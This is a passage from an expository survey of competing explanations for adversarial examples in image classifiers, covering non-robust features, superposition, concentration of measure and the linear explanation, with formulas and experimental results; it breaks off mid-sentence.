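Medical images offer a more practical test of how useful nonrobust features are. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random relabelling experiment on five collections. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, the new network's accuracy averaged 59.24% across classes, compared with 11% for guessing. Because the labels were random, leaked robust features may account for part of this accuracy.

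They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features. On unaltered PathMNIST images, the ordinary network scored higher, 88.55% to 76.08%. On images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the adversarially trained network scored higher, 45.78% to 24.89%. Non-robust features thus seem to help only when new images closely resemble the training images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that these features can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs.

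Crawford and colleagues examined how many adversarial examples use such features. They made adversarial examples for one network and recorded how much each changed the average output of four others, trained the same way from different random seeds. If the average hardly changed, they called the example an adversarial bug, meaning a flaw specific to one network. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs when only small perturbations were allowed, but most attacks also changed the other networks' output when larger ones were allowed.

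Under this measure, any perturbation that affects the other networks counts as using features of the data, so the measure cannot independently show that features cause transfer. But Crawford and colleagues found a second difference that supports the distinction. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label, compared with only 3.9% of examples constructed not to transfer. Of the examples constructed not to transfer, 85.7% returned to the correct class.

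Other researchers accept the relabelling result but explain it without hidden class features. In the dimpled manifold model, Shamir and colleagues take a network whose boundary passes just below pictures of cats and just above pictures of guacamole. An attack pushes each cat down through the boundary, where it is labelled "guacamole", and each guacamole up, where it is labelled "cat". A second network trained to separate these displaced images can learn a boundary close to the first one, which leaves the original cats on the correct side. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions.

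## The superposition explanation: more features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to the patterns that networks learn, while the superposition explanation traces them to how networks store those patterns. Here "feature" refers more broadly to any property of the input that a layer represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout, whether or not a small perturbation can reverse it. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, their representations must overlap, so an attacker can change one feature by slightly changing many others.

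### Storing features in overlapping directions

The idea comes from research into what goes on inside neural networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the outputs of its neurons. If feature i has the value aᵢ and the direction vᵢ, of length 1, the layer's activations are

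h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ (i ≠ j) aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

Researchers call the sum on the right interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with n dimensions has room for only n such directions. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

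The overlaps do little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Few features are then active at once, and a ReLU can remove much of the interference between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers all three features correctly from only two numbers. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and the layer's output is the same as for an input with no active features.

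Elhage and colleagues observed such arrangements in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

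### A sum over features instead of pixels

Suppose a layer has to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. For d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap (a dot product, ignoring its sign) of

√( (d − m) / (m(d − 1)) )

or more, which is about 0.20 here. The root mean square of all the overlaps has the same lower limit, so the problem is not confined to one unlucky pair.

For simplicity, suppose every overlap is either 0.2 or −0.2. On an ordinary input where a single feature is active with a value of 0.5, each of the other 99 features has a reading of +0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.1, a constant added before the ReLU, removes the positive ones but also lowers the active feature's reading from 0.5 to 0.4.

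Now take a blank input and let an attacker change 99 features by only 0.01 each, choosing every sign so that the change pushes the remaining feature upwards. The reading of that feature rises by

99 × 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.2

which is twice what the bias removes, so the network registers a feature that isn't there. With random signs the shift would typically be about 0.02, and the bias would hide it. The 99 changes together have an L2 norm of about 0.1. Spending that whole budget on the target feature itself would raise its reading by only 0.1.

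This is the same dot product as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels and overlaps in place of weights. Superposition gives a reason why irrelevant features have any weight in the sum. If the directions were at right angles, changing the other 99 features would not affect the target.

An attacker controls pixels rather than features, so has to find pixel changes that nudge the features in the right way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, suggests that an attacker can exploit interference at every layer, so that the errors accumulate through the network. On this account, perturbations look like noise because they work through many features whose only connection to the target is that they overlap with it. To explain the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations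 contain mixtures of features that are useful in their own right, and that a second network can learn from them.

### Changing superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed in their toy models. They were cautious about extending any of their results, writing that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

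Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment. Their toy model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The inputs are the features, so superposition is easy to measure. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of stored features, and dividing it by the 20 dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis controlled this number through sparsity, training 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 100% and 10% of the time. They then attacked each model with perturbations whose L2 length was at most a tenth of the average input's.

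Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks constructed directly from the weights. The one exception was a dip where the models arranged their features in opposite pairs, which Gorton and Lewis leave unexplained. One possible reason is that each feature in a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to add up.

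Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis expect any distortion to work against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attacker to exploit. They also tested how training for robustness affects superposition. Adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the pair of models they compared most closely, the robust model had about half the average interference of the ordinary one.

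Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced this second result and found that adversarially trained models drop more features. To see which ones, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to represent robust features, and the values of 70 others by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weakened features at all four sparsity levels, while an ordinary model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

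This would connect superposition to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the set-up made the outcome likely. The attack budget was again a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 for these data. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could change any weak feature by several times its maximum value. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently led to more dropped features.

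### Indirect measurements in image networks

Nobody knows all the features in a real network, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned collection. Gorton and Lewis trained them on ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For a fixed number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, since fewer features are easier to model. Shi and colleagues point out that other differences between the networks might also lower the error, and that nobody has tested for them.

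Adversarial images should also activate more features than ordinary ones if attacks work through interference. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, and in the earlier stages neither attack raised it by more than about 40%.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, as they could in the toy models. They can show that adversarial training changes an indirect measure of superposition, but not that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable, or how much of its vulnerability superposition would explain.

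Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the features. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

F is 10 when ten features are equally active, and close to 1 when one of the ten accounts for nearly all the activity. Adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value on two-class problems and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class problems. Wider networks tended to gain features, and narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers rose as much as fourfold.

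These results count against the claim that robust networks always have less superposition. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes vulnerability, because F does not measure the overlaps. A network might store more features in an arrangement where fewer of the overlaps help an attacker. Gorton and Lewis saw a hint of this in their toy models, where adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension predicted. Bereska and colleagues warn that the count depends on how the autoencoder is trained, so it is useful only for comparisons.

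### Predicting an attack from the arrangement of features

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) avoids autoencoders by studying a classifier's last layer. The score for class c is w_c·h, where h is the layer's input and w_c is the weight vector for that class, so the weight vectors give the feature directions. If there are more classes than dimensions in h, these directions cannot all be orthogonal.

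They began with an artificial task in which every input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The true class after any perturbation is then a matter of addition. A network of two linear layers compresses the input into a few dimensions and computes the class scores from those. For a given L2 norm, the perturbation that most raises the score of a target class t relative to the original class s is proportional to

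Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where E is the weight matrix of the first layer. In the trained networks, the column of E for evidence of class i pointed in roughly the same direction as wᵢ. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ·(w_t − w_s). If the class directions are at right angles, this is zero for every class except s and t. If they overlap, the attacker can also use evidence for unrelated classes.

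The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by this formula, compared with about zero for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the trained directions were at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

Stevinson and colleagues then turned to photographs and to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the last one and varied its width. For each successful attack, they recorded how much the perturbation changed each class score, and correlated these changes with w_c·(w_t − w_s), leaving out the original and target classes.

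| Images | Correlation, one dimension per five classes | Correlation, one dimension per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 |

For example, an attack that changed a network's classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. Networks without a narrow layer showed the same effect under strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. As the effective number of dimensions in the activations fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

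Part of this correlation follows from the way the scores are computed. Every score is a dot product with h, so any perturbation that moves h roughly along w_t − w_s will produce the predicted pattern, whether or not the overlaps made the attack easier. Removing the overlaps is a more direct test. This protected the network in the artificial task, but Shi and colleagues report that the vision transformers' adversarial robustness stayed low and barely changed with the width of the narrow layer. Overlap between classes in the last layer can't be the main weakness of these networks, although features in earlier layers may still interfere.

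Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. For example, superposition cannot explain the vulnerability of the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, because that model has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

### Similar data, similar overlaps

A perturbation that exploits the overlaps between one network's feature directions should also fool another network with the same overlaps, even if the two networks' activations look different. Rotating all the feature directions together changes the activations but leaves every dot product between the directions unchanged, and in the artificial task the best perturbation depends only on those dot products.

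Stevinson and colleagues propose that correlations in the data lead separately trained networks to arrange their features in similar ways. Features that often occur together would often interfere, so training pushes them into positions where they interfere less. Each of these constraints reduces the number of possible arrangements. To test this, they trained networks from different random seeds on three versions of the artificial task, with seven classes in two dimensions.

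| Correlations in the data | Share of attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | 33% |
| All classes linked in a ring, with neighbours often active together | 98% |

With uncorrelated data, the seven directions were ordered differently from seed to seed, and a perturbation whose effects added up in one network largely cancelled out in another. With the ring, nearly every network learned the same order. Superposition alone therefore gives little reason to expect transfer, which in this experiment depended on the structure of the data.

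This gives the shared direction that the boundary explanation lacked. It also fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that perturbations transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, since two large random halves have almost the same correlations. The evidence for photographs is less direct. The overlaps between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across vision transformers trained from different seeds, and related classes such as cats and dogs tended to be close together. But the transfer rates in the table come from small linear networks, in which the overlaps determine the whole attack.

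## The concentration explanation: errors are near every point in high dimensions

The concentration explanation attributes adversarial examples to geometry, rather than to what networks learn or how they store it, as the earlier explanations do. If the data are spread out over enough dimensions, any classifier that makes some errors must have an error close to almost every input, however the classifier was designed or trained.

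The name comes from concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional probability distributions. On a disc, a region with 1% of the area can sit at the edge, far from most other points. But in high dimensions, every region with 1% of the probability may lie within a short distance of nearly all other points.

### From noisy images to nearby errors

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works out a simple example with Gaussian noise. Suppose a model classifies an image correctly. We make many noisy copies of the image by adding an independent normal random value with standard deviation σ to each of its n pixel values, and the model misclassifies a share μ of these copies.

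Suppose first that the decision boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry a copy across it, and this part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. Such a variable exceeds 2.33σ only 1% of the time. If the model misclassifies 1% of the copies, the boundary must therefore be 2.33σ from the original image. For any error rate below one half, the distance is

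−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The noise itself is much longer, typically about σ√n. For an image with 150,528 values this is 388σ, about 167 times the distance to the nearest error.

A network's boundary is not flat, but a theorem from the 1970s, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, covers error regions of any shape. Suppose we extend a region by ε in every direction. Among all regions with the same probability, the one that gains the least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space with probability μ grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ), so every error region E satisfies

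P(a noisy copy lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

With μ = 1% and ε = 2.33σ, the right-hand side is Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. Doubling the distance to 4.65σ raises this to at least 99%. Errors can thus be rare and still lie close to nearly every input, even if they fill a single half-space rather than the countless tiny pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined.

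The theorem concerns the noisy copies of an image. For the clean image at their center, the formula is exact only if the boundary is flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how well it works for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction.

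Individual images can deviate a good deal from the formula. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different error, "indri", at 0.024.

An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception. It resisted small max-norm perturbations but classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

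Even where the formula holds, it doesn't explain why networks misclassify noisy images. Training on noise only partly prevents these errors. At σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*), using artificial data with a known distribution. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it came from.

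A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million new ones. It was then attacked with a version of PGD that returned the point to its sphere after every step, so each altered input still belonged to its original class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

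A simpler network helps explain how such rare errors arise. Its score is

Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² − 1

where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and training sets the coefficients αᵢ. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients lay outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point on the inner sphere has roughly equal squared coordinates, each about 1/500, so its score depends on the average of the coefficients, and the ones that are too high cancel the ones that are too low. An attacker can move the point along the sphere towards the axes whose coefficients exceed 1. When the researchers supplied fresh training points without limit, the same network learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples. High dimension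 alone was therefore not enough to make it vulnerable.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these spheres. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

For an error rate of 1%, the largest possible average distance to the nearest error is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to about two in a million. In 60 trained networks of three different designs, the average distances came close to the largest possible for their error rates.

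They found no comparable limit for MNIST. They constructed an artificial set of errors, a half-space far out along the direction in which the digits vary most. A sphere has no such direction, because its points vary equally in all directions. The half-space covered 1% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to it was 6.59. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. Geometry and test error therefore do not explain why the network's errors were so close.

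### Theorems about any classifier

Other researchers proved similar results for broader families of data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images from d independent normal variables. Let L be the largest factor by which the generator stretches distances. If no class makes up more than half of the data, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

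1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this is 83%. A typical image has a norm of about √d after suitable rescaling, so a perturbation of length 2L is small relative to the image if d is large and L is not.

Fawzi and colleagues calculated that, for CIFAR-10 and a generator with 100 inputs, a quarter of images must have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's own norm. Real networks were far more fragile, with a quarter of images needing a change of at most 0.02% to fool an ordinary network and 0.2% to fool an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore allows a classifier 500 times more robust than the ordinary network, although they suspect that the true limit is lower than their estimate.

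Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generator. They treat images as points in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, and assume that the probability density of class c never exceeds a bound U. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class c, then a random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, with probability at least

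1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

This formula is the corrected form from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*; the original has a misprint in the exponent. If the images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and 99.3% of them would be vulnerable at ε = 1. In an image with 150,528 values, a perturbation of that size changes each value by less than one brightness step on average. The same formula applies to the max norm, but it gives no guarantee at a typical perturbation limit of 8/255.

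These two theorems apply even to a perfect classifier. But if a perfect classifier gives a nearby image a different label, the image belongs to another class, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The theorems also apply to people, since people classify images. If no small change alters how people label an image, natural images cannot meet the assumptions closely enough for the theorems to guarantee small perturbations. Fawzi and colleagues draw this conclusion and suggest that a smooth generator with very many inputs would be a poor model of natural images.

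*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) avoids this difficulty by requiring that the classifier be wrong about the altered input itself. The theorem therefore assumes that the classifier has some initial error, say 1%. It also assumes that the data come from a concentrated space, where every region with at least half of the probability lies close to nearly all of the rest. The proof extends the error region to cover half of the probability, then extends it again to cover almost all of it. For example, if an input consists of n independent parts, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them.

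Many standard mathematical spaces are concentrated in this way, including the set of rotations in n dimensions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses that set to study networks with random weights. But Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images, whose neighbouring pixels are far from independent, form a concentrated space.

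### Images confined to small regions

The main objection to these theorems is that natural images may occupy regions too small for them to apply. Suppose every pixel value in every image of a class falls in the same half of the brightness range. The class then fits in a cube with sides of one half and volume 2⁻ⁿ, so the density bound U is at least 2ⁿ. Shafahi and colleagues' formula then guarantees nothing for perturbations smaller than about 0.47 per pixel (root mean square), nearly the full width of that half.

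Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a classifier resists perturbations of length ε on most images, at least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. For example, suppose the region a classifier assigns to a class is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The images safe from perturbations of length ε lie in a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε, which has a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume. With ε = 0.01 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that is about 4 parts in 10¹⁴. A class spread evenly over the larger ball would therefore have almost no safe images, but one concentrated near the centre could have many.

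Confinement is not sufficient, because two small regions can lie side by side. Pal and colleagues give a sufficient condition that also requires the classes to be well separated. For example, if each class formed a tight cluster far from the others, a classifier could assign every input to the nearest cluster and resist any perturbation shorter than about half the gap between clusters.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, and holds that the theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples on its own. Shafahi and colleagues had reached a similar view after testing enlarged MNIST digits. They attributed vulnerability mainly to the data distribution rather than the number of pixels.

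### Larger images and chosen classes

*The Role of Input Dimensionality* measured how confined image classes are and the effect of image size. It used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to attribute to one of ten generators. All the originals were large, so they could be shrunk to several sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the subject.

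The study estimated the volume of a class from the smallest box around its images, with sides along the principal components. It expressed the volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more confined class. On all three collections, the average λ rose with resolution, from 0.80–1.28 at 32×32 pixels to 2.27–2.91 at 96×96. With λ at 2.27, Shafahi and colleagues' formula does not guarantee an adversarial example below a mean squared change of about 0.72 per pixel value, where the largest possible change is 1.

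The boxes may be too small, because the samples can miss much of a class's natural variety. Each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand original images, which the study expanded to at least 30,000 with flips, crops and other alterations. But the gap between 0.72 and the changes that real attacks need is very large.

The study then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four training methods or defences, and four image sizes on each collection. For each size it selected the most robust network and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the images. The table gives the results in millionths, with targeted attacks averaged over the target classes.

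| Images | Untargeted, 64 pixels square | Untargeted, 400 pixels square | Targeted, 64 pixels square | Targeted, 400 pixels square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 43 | 2,550 | 97 |
| Food | 315 | 57 | 1,120 | 149 |
| AI-generated pictures | 71 | 3.3 | 246 | 13 |

The mean squared change needed for an untargeted attack fell by a factor of between 6 and 22. Since the larger images have 39 times as many pixel values, the L2 norm of the change still rose, for example from about 2.9 to 4.6 on the seed images. If the concentration theorems applied with a fixed density bound, the L2 norm would stay roughly constant and the mean squared change would fall about 39-fold. The mean squared change therefore fell in the predicted direction but by less than predicted, and the data violate the theorems' assumptions.

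The study also extended Shafahi and colleagues' theorem to targeted attacks. If the classifier assigns every class at least a fraction V of the cube's volume, reaching a chosen class requires an extra L2 distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π). For V = 1/1,000 this is 1.5 regardless of the number of pixels, so the extra change per pixel should approach zero as images grow. In the experiments, the absolute gap between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank as images grew. The ratio of their mean squared changes fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on the seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 on the food, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on the AI-generated pictures.

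### Nearby errors and transfer

The theorems do not by themselves explain why separate models err on the same inputs. Like the boundary explanation, they imply that each model has an error near the image but do not determine its direction.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that shared perturbations exist under their assumptions. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the data, and no class is too large, their guarantee for a perturbation that fools both classifiers is only 2δ lower than for one that fools just one. This is because the inputs that neither classifier assigns to a given class still make up at least half of the data, so most images of that class lie close to one of these inputs.

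An attacker with access to only one model may not find a perturbation that fools both, even if one exists. For example, if two linear classifiers have perpendicular weight vectors and each misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, moving the image 2.33σ towards each boundary fools both, and the combined step is only 3.29σ long. But a perturbation computed from the first classifier's gradient is perpendicular to the second's weight vector, so it leaves the second's score unchanged. Concentration of measure gives no reason to expect two models' boundaries to face similar directions.

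## Are trained networks linear enough for the linear explanation?

The linear explanation gives a reason for two models' boundaries to face similar directions. If both networks behave roughly like linear classifiers fitted to similar data, their weights should be similar too. This depends on how closely a trained network resembles a linear classifier. Tanay and Griffin raised three objections that apply however close that resemblance is, because they concern exactly linear models.

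### Do larger images make the attack easier?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the shift an attacker can cause in a linear model's score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin replied that the ordinary score also grows with the number of pixels, so the shift need not grow relative to it.

To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 to 200 pixels square by interpolation. They added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel at both sizes to make the images vary more. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Since the large images have 51 times as many pixels, the root mean square change per pixel was nearly the same, at 0.164 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones.

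Whether this result generalises depends on how the pixels combine. Let m be the average magnitude of a weight, n the number of pixels and s the typical size of a pixel value, measured from its average. The attacker's shift is εmn. If the pixels contribute to the ordinary score independently, with either sign, their contributions mostly cancel and the score is typically about ms√n. Then

shift / score ≈ εmn / (ms√n) = (ε/s) · √n

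and larger images are easier to attack. But suppose we enlarge an image by copying each pixel k times, and copy the weights in the same way. The score and the shift both grow k-fold, so their ratio stays the same. With independent pixels, the 51-fold enlargement of MNIST would have let the attacker make a change about seven times smaller per pixel. The actual saving was about 5%.

But a classifier trained on enlarged images doesn't have to have copied weights. If the k weights on a block of identical pixels have random signs, they add up to only about m√k instead of mk, so the block contributes less to the ordinary score. The attacker can still change each pixel separately and gain the full εmk. The ratio then grows like √n again, even though enlarging the image adds no information.

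Convolutional networks seem to behave in this second way. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels square to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy did not depend on the size, but the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's elements grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training weakened this dependence. When it was strong enough to nearly remove the dependence, accuracy began to fall.

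Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the square root to the usual starting weights, whose average size m is proportional to 1/√n. The shift εmn therefore grows like ε√n while the score stays about the same size. This corrects the 2014 estimate that the shift grows like n. They prove the √n growth for a wide class of untrained ReLU networks, and the CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that it persists after ordinary training.

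The vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures from the previous section fall between the two cases. As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels square, √n rose about sixfold, while the root mean square change needed for an untargeted attack fell by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 4.6. The MNIST experiment refutes the claim that more pixels always make a linear model easier to fool, but its result does not carry over to deep networks.

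### Linear models that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin also object that linear behaviour is not sufficient for adversarial examples. They cite the toy problem of half-noise images, where the linear classifier has no adversarial examples. They argue that the linear explanation does not predict which sets of images will have them.

The linear formula does give the right answer here if we put in the weights. Suppose the classifier has a weight of 1 on each of the 5,000 pixels in the right half and 0 elsewhere, with its boundary at mid-grey. A white right half then has a score of 5,000 × 0.5, or 2,500. To reach the boundary, the attacker must change each of these pixels by the score divided by the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which is 0.5, or half the brightness range. The change is this large because all 5,000 pixels are white, which gives the highest score possible with these weights.

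The 2014 argument lacks an explanation of why training on real images should produce weights that are large compared with the scores. Boundary tilting and non-robust features are two proposed explanations.

The remaining objection is that the perturbations that fool linear models look different from those that fool deep networks. On MNIST, the perturbations that fool linear models are plainly visible and vary smoothly across the image, while the one that fooled GoogLeNet was faint and fine-grained. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that people would not recognise the MNIST pattern as having to do with 3s and 7s, but Tanay and Griffin show that it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. They conclude that the failures of linear models on MNIST do little to explain those of deep networks.

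However, their later experiments show that a linear model can have either kind of perturbation. With too little regularisation, the support vector machine trained on noisy toy images had faint, meaningless-looking perturbations, although it was still exactly linear. How a perturbation looks depends on the weights the model has learned, so this is an objection to using MNIST as evidence and leaves open whether deep networks are close to linear.

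### Counting the linear pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised an algorithm that finds every point where a ReLU network changes from one linear piece to another along a straight line between two inputs. If a unit's input goes from q at the start of the line to r at the end, it crosses zero at a fraction

−q / (r − q)

of the way along. With q = −1 and r = 3, for example, the unit switches on a quarter of the way along. The algorithm cuts the line at every such crossing in the first layer. Within each piece the inputs to the next layer change linearly, so it can repeat the procedure there, and so on through the network.

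Sotoudeh and Thakur took the linear explanation to assume that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. They drew lines from each test image to two altered versions, one made with the fast gradient sign method and the other with random noise of the same size. The adversarial lines crossed many pieces. In one comparison, an ordinarily trained network had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length along the adversarial line as along the random one. They concluded that this fundamental assumption is false, and that networks are unusually non-linear in adversarial directions.

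But the number of pieces doesn't measure how sharply the function bends between them. A function whose slope alternates between 1 and 1.01 can have thousands of pieces and still be almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues' own plots show scores with occasional bends. A unit switches when its input crosses zero, and a step aligned with the gradient may shift many units' inputs further than a random step of the same length, which could explain the extra pieces in the adversarial direction.

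A roughly constant gradient would be enough for the linear explanation, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured how much the gradient changes. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece along the adversarial line, giving longer pieces more weight. The average difference was more than 250%.

This is a more serious problem for the linear explanation than the count. But the comparison covers the whole gradient, and the attack depends only on the slope along its own step. Suppose the gradient of a network for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values, has length 1 and normally distributed elements. The slope in the gradient-sign direction is the sum of the elements' magnitudes, about 44. Adding a random vector of length 2.5 changes the gradient by 250%, but typically changes this slope by only about 2.5, or 6%. Real gradients may not change so randomly, and the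 measurement doesn't show whether they do. The result rules out an image and its adversarial example sharing one linear piece, but a weaker version of the linear explanation, in which the slope along the attack stays roughly constant, remains possible.

### One gradient step on a random network

For networks with random weights, this weaker version is a theorem. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

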